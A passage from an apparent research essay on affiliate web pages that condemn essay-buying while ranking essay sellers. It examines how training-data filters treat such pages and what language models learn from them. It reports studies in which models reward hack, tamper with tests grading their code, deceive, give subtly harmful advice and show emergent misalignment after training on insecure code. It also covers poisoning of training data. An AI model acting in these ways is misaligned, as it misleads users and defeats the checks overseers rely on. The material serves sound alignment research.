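Affiliates use lists and reviews more than any other format, so it matters how quality classifiers score them. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, with separate formats for advertising, listicles and reviews, and found that both standard classifiers change the mix of formats in a corpus as a side effect. But even an exact figure for how many listicles a classifier removes would be weak evidence that it catches pages that condemn a harm while promoting it, because an honest comparison of kettles and a ranking of essay sellers have the same format.

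Developers may also have good reasons to keep such text. For *Register Always Matters* (2025), researchers trained small models, each on one register of web text, and compared them on standard benchmarks. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as news or reviews. A developer who selects registers this way will keep reviews if they raise benchmark scores, and a dishonest review may do that as well as an honest one.

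Reflection AI, which develops models whose weights anyone can download, describes a current successor to earlier classifiers in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This small classifier learned from several hundred thousand pages labelled by a stronger language model. The company tested it on pages that people had picked because their quality was obvious but a classifier might misjudge it. The new classifier had a 0.91 chance of ranking a good page above a bad one, compared with 0.65 for DCLM and 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu. Random guessing would score 0.5.

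The test pages included well-written documents on taboo subjects, presumably because the company wanted a classifier that does not mistake an unpleasant topic for bad writing. That is a reasonable aim for a quality classifier, but another filter would have to screen for topic. The company's main test was whether models trained on the selected pages needed less computing power to learn to predict text, and an insincere page can still help with that.

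The clearest evidence that form can outweigh substance comes from computer code. Zhang and colleagues examined code from a service that deliberately supplies faulty material to programs that collect training data. About two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, broken logic or similar defects. A public curation pipeline kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. The exact figures don't apply to articles, because the pipeline handles only code, but the web filters have the same weakness. In one simulation by Graf and colleagues, a page with an added comment that gravity does not exist in Australia comfortably passed the quality filter, because the filter scored the whole page and one absurd sentence changed the score too little.

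The part of the Quillmoor page most like educational writing is its explanation that cheating is unfair and that students could lose their degrees for it. Adding that explanation might therefore raise the page's quality score and make a harm classifier less likely to flag it. This is speculation, and two sentences may be too few to affect either score, but affiliates who write at greater length about law and safety could be making their pages more likely to become training data without having considered it.

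### Duplicates and overall survival

Deduplication mostly changes how often a text appears in the training data, since it usually keeps one copy of each. Reflection AI began with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact duplicates of the extracted text left 97 billion. Removing near-duplicates then cut the English portion by another 53%. This second step should remove most copies of pages that affiliates make from a template, like the nearly identical PDFs that Patane found. It is less likely to catch articles that a chatbot writes afresh each time, even if they all recommend the same service.

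Copied disclaimers are also likely to survive deduplication. Nearly all the essay sellers that Draper and colleagues studied used the research-only statement, but a filter that compares whole documents will not remove a sentence shared by sites that otherwise differ. Graf and colleagues traced short comments on other people's pages and found that deduplication made no difference.

That study offers the best available estimate of how much text gets through a whole pipeline. Using a method they call HalfLife, the researchers simulated adding comments to archived web pages, so that no real site was affected, and then followed the comments through the curation process for Dolma 3, an open dataset. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they scanned. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the added comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, although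 the paper's introduction says 0.15%.

The 0.13% does not apply to affiliates, who own their pages and don't need to post in a stranger's comment section. The 5.5% is more relevant, but it mostly reflects the pages that hosted the comments. The simple rules kept 28.8% of these pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of what was left, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. The language filter should remove few English pages, so if the other two steps treated all languages alike, about one English page in seven would pass all three. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, which suggests that what the comments said had little effect on the filtering.

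After Reflection AI removed near-duplicates, rule-breaking pages and low-quality pages from its English web text, 6.7 trillion of the 100.8 trillion tokens remained, a similarly low survival rate of nearly 7%. This rate is not directly comparable with the one from Graf and colleagues, who counted pages rather than tokens. Still, most web text of every kind clearly fails to become training data. If condemn-and-promote pages survive at the average rate, filtering will greatly reduce their number but not their share of the corpus. Their share will rise if they are better written than the average web page.

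Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages containing a claim that one company was better than a rival, and the claim survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. A rewritten condemn-and-promote page might also keep its recommendation, but it is unclear whether it would keep the disapproval. A paraphrase that kept only one of the two would turn the page into a plain advertisement or a plain warning.

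Promotional text that gets past filters can affect a model, at least a small one. Graf and colleagues trained models on web text in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without the added text. After further training as an assistant, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect disappeared. The added text contained no moral judgement of the companies, and 0.1% is a much larger share than one group of affiliates could probably reach.

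### What developers say they remove

Most companies say little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of Claude, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text. They also noticed that openness declined over time, as developers shifted attention from pretraining data to post-training.

By comparison, Reflection AI discloses an unusual amount about its filtering. It says it removed sexually explicit and similar material and scrubbed sensitive personal information from its pretraining data. It also recorded whether each page's domain was on a public blocklist and how many banned words the page contained. But the company does not say which blocklist categories or how many banned words would get a page removed. It plans to add detection tailored to individual harms.

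An article ranking nudify services would therefore have had a fair chance of being removed from Beam's training data because of its sexual content. An article ranking essay services would have gone through the quality filters and perhaps a blocklist. To address particular harms, Reflection AI relied mainly on post-training, teaching Beam to refuse requests in every area its safety policy covered.

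## What next-word prediction should in theory teach from such a page

Suppose the Quillmoor page gets past the filters and becomes training data. The model works through it one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program then adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next would have had a slightly higher one. The quantity that the program tries to reduce is called the loss:

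loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

The sum covers every token in the corpus. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

The sum has one term for the word "cheating" in the sentence that condemns bought essays and another for "Quillmoor" after the numeral 1, and both are calculated the same way. The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting either the condemnation or the list that follows. No term measures whether cheating is wrong or whether Quillmoor's writers are any good. Someone who has heard a politician's speech forty times can finish the sentences without intending to vote for the politician, and a model can likewise lower its loss on this page without agreeing with any of it.

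*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a good language model as one whose probabilities closely match those of the language it models, and says this is why developers train on cross-entropy, the average of the same loss. By that definition, a model that learned only the condemnation would be a worse language model than one that learned the list as well.

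Training on the page still has side effects, because it changes the same weights that produce the model's answers to everything else. Many changes to the weights would improve the predictions for this page equally, and the formula doesn't determine which of them will happen. The rest of the corpus rules out some of them, since a change that helps on one page and hurts on many others will not last. What a model learns from the Quillmoor page therefore depends a good deal on the other pages about essay sellers.

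### A corpus of 1,000 pages

Imagine a corpus with 1,000 pages about essay sellers, in these invented proportions:

| Kind of page | Pages | Open with condemnation | List providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Affiliate page | 600 | 540 | 600 |
| Open advertisement | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Of the 840 pages that open with a condemnation, 540 continue with a list. If a model that has read only the opening gives a list probability q, its total loss at this point over all 840 pages is −540 log q − 300 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 540/840, or about 64%. The average loss is then 0.65 per page. It would be 1.94 if the model treated the condemnation as a sign that no list was coming and gave a list a 5% probability.

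A list follows 64% of condemnations, while 70% of all pages in the corpus have one, so a condemnation does make a list slightly less likely. But without the affiliate pages, only the 300 sincere warnings would open with a condemnation, and the 64% would fall to 0%.

Now a developer applies a filter that removes every promotional page without condemnation (100 advertisements and 60 affiliate pages). It also wrongly removes 60 of the sincere warnings. All 780 remaining pages open with condemnation, and 540 of them have a list, so the share of condemning pages with a list rises to 540/780, or about 69%. Although the filter removed 160 promotional pages, it made condemnation a slightly better sign that a list will follow.

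The figure rises only because the filter wrongly removed 60 warnings. Removing the 160 promotional pages alone would have left it at 64%, since none of them opened with condemnation. The rise also requires the filter to miss enough of the 540 condemn-and-promote pages, and here it missed them all. If it caught 108 of them, the same one in five as for the warnings, the figure would return to 64%, and if it caught half, the figure would fall to 53%. A filter raises the figure only when it removes a larger share of the sincere warnings than of the condemn-and-promote pages. The 20% error rate on warnings is invented. It is about twice the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly flagged objections to hate speech and misinformation in a study by Gligorić and colleagues.

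The result depends even more on the invented proportions. In the fake nude trade, the word "consent" appeared in one of 3,683 samples from promoters. If only 6 of the 600 affiliate pages opened with condemnation, the figure would be 6/306, or 2%, and the filter would raise it only to 2.4%. The filter would also have worked, cutting the share of all pages with a list from 70% to 2.4%. So the calculation shows that a filter can backfire this way, but it gives no reason to think filters usually do.

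A model also rarely has only the condemnation to predict from. The Quillmoor page's title says it is a top five, so a model given the title should predict a list whatever the next paragraph is about. When a chatbot condemns essay sellers, what it says next also depends on the user's question and its post-training, so the 64% figure doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would go on to recommend one.

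### Five things a model might learn

A model could learn at least five different things from the page, and each would help it predict some of the text:

- the stated norm, that handing in a bought essay is cheating
- approval of the conduct, meaning that it is fine to help people buy essays
- the sequence "disclaimer, then list", as a habit of composition
- the providers' names and reputations, such as Quillmoor's punctuality
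- a model of an insincere author, who condemns a service for show and is paid to promote it

They lead to different behaviour, at least if each is taken on its own and carries over to the finished chatbot.

| What the model learns | Answer to a moral question | Answer to a request for a recommendation | Use of disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated norm | Calls it cheating | Discourages the user or declines | Warns, and stops there |
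| Approval of the conduct | Is more lenient | Ranks sellers readily | Seldom adds one |
| "Disclaimer, then list" | Calls it cheating, and may list sellers unasked | Warns, then ranks sellers | Is likelier to give a list after a warning than without one |
| Names and reputations | No change | Is no more willing to help, but puts Quillmoor first if it does | No change |
| Insincere author | Calls it cheating | Warns, then steers the user to a favoured seller | Uses them as cover, on other subjects too |

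Asking the model a moral question does little to show which of the five lessons it learned, since three of them lead to the same answer. Asking for a recommendation is more informative, but a model that warns the user and then ranks some sellers could have learned either that sequence or a picture of an insincere author. To tell these two apart, a researcher would have to ask about something that no such page covered, perhaps a dubious loan company. A habit tied to the wording of essay pages should not show up in the answer, but a general picture of people who disapprove for show and sell for money might.

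Of the lessons a model could learn from a page that both condemns and promotes cheating, approval of cheating seems the least likely. No sentence on the page approves of it, so the model would have to infer approval from the matter-of-fact comparison of price and speed. Open advertisements make the same comparison without condemning cheating, so they would teach approval more effectively.

The names and reputations are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with morals. A chatbot that refuses to recommend any essay seller may still have learned that Quillmoor never misses a deadline. It could repeat the claim when answering an innocent question, for instance if a parent finds the name on a bank statement and asks whether the company is reputable.

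Post-training could instead explain why a chatbot warns and then recommends. Developers reward chatbots for being both helpful and careful, and a chatbot that compromises between the two will give a warning followed by the requested help, even if its pretraining data contained no affiliate pages.

### Inferring the author from the text

A model trained only to predict text can often predict a page better by inferring what sort of person wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy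 from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. Andreas also started the network from the average internal state for the first group's articles, and 89% of what it then generated matched that group's beliefs.

The network learned that authors who believed everything were a third kind of author, rather than blending the other two groups into a compromise. About a third of the articles it wrote were of a kind that only such an author would write. A model trained on enough affiliate pages could similarly learn a kind of author who condemns a service and then ranks its sellers, and keep that author distinct from the university that only condemns it.

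If models do this well, the 64% matters much less, because it holds only if the model can't tell one condemnation from another. A model that recognises an affiliate page from the tone of the first sentence would give the list a probability near 100%. If it recognises a university page instead, the probability would be near zero. The affiliate pages would then do little damage to what the model has learned about sincere disapproval.

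Real authors don't fall neatly into three groups with fixed beliefs, but Andreas describes a case close to this one. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether the hidden rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. By fixing the unit's value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. The unit tracked the attitude a reviewer expressed, whether or not the reviewer held it, so paid praise for Quillmoor would presumably have activated it just as well as honest praise.

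A prompt can also change which author a model imitates. Andreas cites work by Lin and colleagues on questions that people on the internet often get wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. Two other prompts changed that figure without giving away any answers. Attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised it to 58%, and including conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

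The persona hypothesis, proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), is that a model can group authors who share features, then use the group to tell true statements from false ones and to predict how members will behave in settings where the model has never seen them. A model might group affiliates by their scores out of ten, phrases like "best for tight budgets" and the commission line. It could then guess what an affiliate would write about a product that no affiliate page in its training data had mentioned, which is what the insincere-author lesson requires. The hypothesis may fit truthful authors better, because they tend to agree with one another, whereas affiliates praise whoever pays them.

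### Why one page may hide the motive

Tracking an author's motive improves a model's predictions only if the motive affects the words. An honest reviewer who thinks Quillmoor is the best seller and a paid reviewer who has never tried it could write identical rankings. In that case, distinguishing between the reviewers would not help the model predict the text.

A formula used by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, makes the difficulty plain. It comes from psychological research on how people treat advice from someone with an interest in the outcome, and describes what the adviser is trying to maximise:

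joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, which is 1 for a pure altruist and 0 for someone who cares only about their own gain. Quillmoor's first place is equally consistent with a λ of 1 and an excellent service, or a λ of 0 and a generous commission. The reader has to work out the benevolence, the quality and the commission from that one ranking.

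The two explanations become easier to distinguish across many pages. One site might call five different essay sellers "best overall" in five articles. The same sentence of praise might appear on forty sites with only the seller's name changed, or students on a forum might complain about the company that every list puts first. An honest reviewer could have written any one of these pages, but honest reviewing is a poor explanation for all of them together.

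Commission lines should help most. Andreas points out that models often wrongly infer hidden properties like an author's goals, and suggests that even a small number of documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. A commission line is such a label, supplied by the author. A model that saw the line on some affiliate pages could learn what else those pages had in common, and then recognise the motive on pages where a text extractor had removed the line.

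Wu and colleagues studied how models handle motives in a text they are reading, not how they learn about motives in training, but the results fit this account. The researchers gave models short scenarios that stated who was recommending something and what that person stood to gain, then checked whether each model's opinion of the recommended option followed from its own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentive. For GPT-4o, the correlation between its opinions and those predicted from its ratings was 0.91. When the researchers repeated the test with transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, where the incentive is less explicit, the correlation stayed below 0.2 for all three models. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised it to at most 0.31. The models also did worse on the longest transcripts than on the shortest. They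 all date from 2024, and current models may well do better. Still, a long affiliate article contains much besides the motive, and most of that is more useful for predicting the next word.

### From the author to the assistant

Even if a model has learned the insincere affiliate as a type of author, a chatbot built on the model won't necessarily behave like one. The model has also learned to predict con men in novels and the judges who sentence them, and the chatbot can't behave like all of them.

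In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, propose an account of how one character comes to dominate. They say the idea isn't new. On their account, the chatbot that users talk to is a character, the Assistant, much like a character in a story the language model is writing. In the formal version, pretraining teaches a range of possible characters, and each post-training example makes the characters who would have given that answer more likely and the others less likely.

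Suppose the Assistant is equally likely at the start to be a sincere adviser or an insincere affiliate. Both would call it cheating to hand in a bought essay, so training on a thousand examples of that answer would leave the odds even. If the adviser would refuse to name a seller nine times in ten and the affiliate once in ten, a single example of the Assistant refusing would make the adviser nine times as likely as the affiliate. Post-training that covers only moral opinions would therefore not rule out the affiliate, but adding a few examples of the right conduct would nearly eliminate it.

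Real training is messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think that treating post-training as only an update of this kind goes somewhat too far. They also don't claim that the Assistant is the same in every conversation. A user who types "best essay services, ranked" has written something much like the title of an affiliate page, which might be enough to make the model write as the affiliate again.

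*Story Imprinting* (2026) directly tested whose character the Assistant takes on. The researchers trained a chatbot on 8,000 short stories about people. Half of the stories had a helpful character and half had a dismissive one. In 2,000 of the stories with a helpful character, that character started talking about bees when told not to do something. In 2,000 of the stories with a dismissive character, that character did the same with crows. In the remaining stories, nobody gave such an order and neither animal came up. The researchers swapped the animals in a second run, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the chatbot showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the Assistant takes most from characters who resemble it.

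That is reassuring only if affiliates don't resemble the Assistant, but they do resemble it in manner. The Quillmoor page is polite and well organised, and it uses a numbered list. Patane found that some promoters have a chatbot write their articles, which presumably sound like a chatbot throughout. Most affiliates are human, but that probably doesn't reduce their influence on the Assistant, because in preliminary tests stories about AI characters had no significantly greater influence than stories about people.

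The resemblance is weaker in character. In *Story Imprinting*, one of the helpful character's rivals was a saboteur, who seems helpful but gives subtly harmful advice. The saboteur is the study's closest match to an affiliate, and the chatbot took after the plainly helpful character more often. But when the researchers instructed the chatbot to play a saboteur, it showed the saboteur's quirk instead. The model had learned both quirks, and the instruction determined which one appeared.

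A model can also learn a bad habit from a character who isn't bad in general. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about helpful people. In 100 of the stories, the helper responded to an insult by switching to subtly harmful advice. The trained chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with a user who stayed polite. A version trained without those 100 stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. An affiliate similarly mixes good and bad behavior if they give sound information about prices and deadlines and mislead readers only about which seller is best.

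The study also has evidence on unstated attitudes. In one set of stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narrator described stiff fingers and reluctant pauses. After training on these stories, the chatbot chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the character's body language suggested enjoyment. So a model can pick up an attitude from many small hints and act on it. However, the character never claimed to like spreadsheets, so the hints didn't contradict any stated view, whereas on the Quillmoor page the author states a view and then acts against it.

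In all these experiments, the researchers took a finished chatbot and trained it on thousands of similar stories. Normal training runs in the opposite order: a developer starts with a vast and varied corpus and turns the result into a chatbot later. The characters' quirks carried over much less when the researchers trained a model that had not been through post-training and mixed the stories with text more like a pretraining corpus.

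Post-training can reverse the expected effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave one model extra text about AI systems that misbehave. On questions about the scenarios in that text, it chose the bad option somewhat more often before post-training than a model without the extra text. After both models had identical post-training, the first model chose the bad option less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly. If the same is true of affiliates, a model that has trained on text from thousands of them and learned to recognise the type could end up as a more honest chatbot than one that has trained on text from only a few.

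## Experiments that set what training text says against what it shows

Researchers can test whether a model learns more from what authors state or from what they do by training it on text in which the two disagree. Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Tell, Don't Show*. By their account, nobody had yet tested plain statements against the pattern in a set of examples. They fine-tuned existing models, which means they trained them further on a small amount of new text. That text combined demonstrations (examples for the model to imitate) with descriptions, many of which stated something the demonstrations would not lead a model to expect.

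### Statements against examples

In the first task, the demonstrations trained a small chatbot, Llama-2 7B Chat, to begin with "Sorry" and refuse when a user asked about a body part, and to begin with "Sure" and help when asked about an object such as a chair. The descriptions covered a few body parts and objects that the demonstrations left out. For example, the model might train on many paraphrases of the rule that chatbots should answer questions about elbows. Meinke and Evans then asked about elbows and compared the model's odds of beginning with "Sure" with those of a model trained only on the demonstrations.

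They give effects as changes in the natural logarithm of the odds, so a change of 0.69 doubles the odds. Here the change was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. That would raise a 1% chance of an answer to a little under 2%. (The paper says 3%, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

The second task was to write short profiles of teachers. In the demonstrations, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. The descriptions were about countries not in the demonstrations and stated, for example, that nearly all teachers in Italy were women. The last column of the table shows how each effect would change a 20% chance.

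| Model | Parameters | Change in log odds | 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

Model size mattered less than Meinke and Evans had expected. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect on it was less than twice as large. The descriptions influenced both Llama models more than any GPT-3 model, and the smaller Llama more than the larger one. Meinke and Evans call the effects small in absolute terms. That is fair for GPT-3, but a rise from a 20% chance to about half is substantial.

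In the third task, a GPT-3 model was trained on weather reports in which rain became steadily more likely from January to October. Sentences describing November or December as sunny or rainy changed the log odds by 0.34, enough to raise a probability of 20% to 26%. In a variant where years alternated between mostly sunny and mostly rainy, the sentences had no measurable effect.

A model could produce results like these just by associating words, since "female" had appeared near the name of the country. Meinke and Evans therefore rewrote the teacher descriptions with "men" and "women", so that the words they were measuring never appeared next to the country. The effect on the largest GPT-3 model fell from 0.52 to 0.35. It was 0.22 when the descriptions named only a country's big cities. Word association may explain some of the original effect, but probably not all.

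A stated claim can therefore influence a model even when the examples contradict it, although the examples had more influence in most of these tests. But the training text was quite unlike an affiliate page. Its statements and examples were in separate documents and never concerned the same country or body part, whereas the Quillmoor page contains both the condemnation and the ranking. A claim about Italian teachers is also a factual prediction that a profile can confirm or contradict, but no ranking of essay sellers could show that cheating is acceptable.

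### Documents about reward hacking

Later work used far more text and more realistic documents, and measured how chatbots behaved on tasks. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported an experiment at Anthropic in January 2025. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while defeating its intent, as when a programmer makes code pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers had a chatbot write two large sets of documents about Anthropic's model, Claude, one describing it as hacking whenever it can and the other as never hacking. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

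Hu and colleagues trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with some incentive to cheat. In one task, the model had to write a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A review counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems, much as a dishonest affiliate's review would. The researchers also checked the models' written reasoning for signs of pursuing reward for its own sake.

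| Model | Measure | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest | Reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku | Reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Some models were exceptions. The "always hacks" documents did not increase hacking in the second-largest model, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The "never hacks" documents did not reduce hacking in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task.

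In the oddest result, the "never hacks" documents made the largest model hack less but reason about reward more. One of the facts the researchers built those documents around was that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximise reward. They think some of the documents therefore argued against hacking by discussing how to maximise reward. The model seems to have learned to reason about reward from these arguments, as well as to avoid hacking.

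Something similar could happen with a warning about essay sellers. One of the Quillmoor page's reasons against handing in a bought essay is that students could lose their degrees, which depends on their getting caught. A model that learned this reason might discourage cheating in general but treat a promise that nobody will find out as answering the objection. This is a conjecture, since Hu and colleagues did not test anything like it.

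The "always hacks" set had 149.9 million tokens and the "never hacks" set 92.3 million, and each model went through its set three times. Most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they made the claims artificially prominent by using so many documents and placing them all at the end of pretraining, whereas affiliate pages are scattered among billions of others. The documents also described the conduct of the model being trained, while affiliates write about essay sellers. And an account of Claude hacking that neither condemns nor recommends it is more like a news report than an affiliate page that links to a seller.

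After training on the "always hacks" documents and a simplified final stage that rewarded only correct formatting, Claude Haiku was more deceptive and in rare cases tampered with the tests grading its code. More realistic post-training eliminated both increases, except that deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5% in one version. Ordinary reward hacking still increased slightly, though some of the increases may be due to chance. The benefit of the "never hacks" documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers, but disappeared after training on example answers written by others.

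An effect can also fade and later reappear. Hu and colleagues took models that showed little reward-seeking after post-training and trained them further in a way that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained earlier on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

Work from 2026 gives conflicting answers on how long the effects of training on documents about a model's constitution, its developer's written account of how it should behave, last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) summarises several studies. Kutasov and colleagues reported that the effects persisted through later training for harmlessness. Korbak and colleagues found that some effects faded when the model was later trained for capabilities, and Baines and colleagues found that a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased them. This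 last result agrees with Meinke and Evans's earlier finding that examples usually outweigh statements.

### Could a disclaimer mark a source as unreliable?

People discount what they read from a source that has misled them. If a model did the same and treated a disclaimer as a sign of such a source, it might learn less from the ranking that follows.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that a model can learn to discount a source. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions linking the names to the people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition carried one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, such as one identifying xyz as a queen,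 while definitions with the second tag contradicted them.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with one tag and some with the other, but no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first stage. The effect was small, but it became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

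The model also did not fully discount unreliable definitions. In the first stage it partly absorbed them, even though this made its answers slightly worse. When a tag was correct for 95% of the names, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the evidence. It could therefore accept a false claim from a generally trustworthy source.

Two later experiments used related methods. Meinke and Evans added descriptions that matched their demonstrations, to give the model evidence that descriptions were worth believing. This strengthened the effect on all six models in the teacher task but not on the chatbot in the medical task. In 2024 work that Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite, Allen-Zhu and Li put a fixed string in front of useful documents, and the model then answered questions about those documents better.

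A moral disclaimer would make a poor tag, because to work as one it would have to appear mainly on pages whose claims other pages contradict. University websites also call bought essays cheating, and they are mostly accurate, so a model that learned to distrust every page with such a warning would lose useful information about academic rules. The tags also marked definitions as true or false, whereas a warning that cheating is wrong is no reason to doubt that Quillmoor delivers on time.

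The commission line is a better candidate, because it bears on whether the praise is honest. But honest comparisons of kettles carry the same line, and its position could matter. The researchers tried all six orders of the tag, the made-up name and the real name. When they asked the model directly whom a made-up name stood for, the effect appeared only if the real name came last, after the tag. When a model is trained to predict a ranking, its context cannot include a notice at the foot of the page. The prominent disclosure that the FTC advises might help a model too, if it comes before the list.

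Even an explicit denial may have a limited effect. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned more from the "is" statements when tested with direct questions about who someone was, but not when tested on attributes such as the person's country. The definitions were all short and artificial, and the researchers list the lack of realistic data as a limitation. An affiliate's warning is vaguer than "is not" and applies to a whole page.

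### The same conduct with a stated purpose

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the conduct the same and changed only the words around it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment before retesting one part. The original team fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for, without warning the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family.

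For comparison, Betley and colleagues made a second dataset with the same insecure code, except that the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Their explanation was that someone who writes insecure code for a security teacher need not mean any harm.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general technique. Before training on examples with an unwanted trait, a developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait, then omits it when using the model. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code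 examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code.

The instruction has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it did not help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied the method to cheating on code tests, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The more strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before training, the better it usually prevented the model from learning it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out the behaviour in the untrained model, so this measure could not predict which would work.

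Wording mattered in ways that are hard to explain. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. Under the loss formula, if a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish words probable in advance, so the model has little left to learn about when to use them.

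### Behaviour that depends on the prompt

Stating a purpose in the training text does not entirely remove what a model learns from the examples. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. Dubiński and colleagues put the standard test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of these, but almost never did so when asked the questions plainly. A version trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

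Mixing good examples into the training data can similarly hide what a model has learned from bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct also seemed aligned, but 0.41% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled a coding task.

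Affiliate pages are also mixed with a great deal of harmless text. If a chatbot ranks essay sellers when a request is worded like an affiliate page's title, testing it only with plain questions would miss this. The insecure-code examples differ from affiliate pages because they are conversations in which the assistant itself does the harm. The wrongdoer on an affiliate page is a stranger writing for the public, so a model may be less likely to treat the conduct as its own.

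### Why disapproval is different from a purpose

When a user asks for insecure code to teach a class, the request explains why the assistant wrote it without implying a bad motive. Condemning a practice before promoting it instead removes an innocent explanation. An author who ranks essay sellers without comment might never have thought about the ethics, but one who first calls the practice cheating clearly has. If models do generalise from the motives they infer, a condemnation could make the ranking that follows more damaging.

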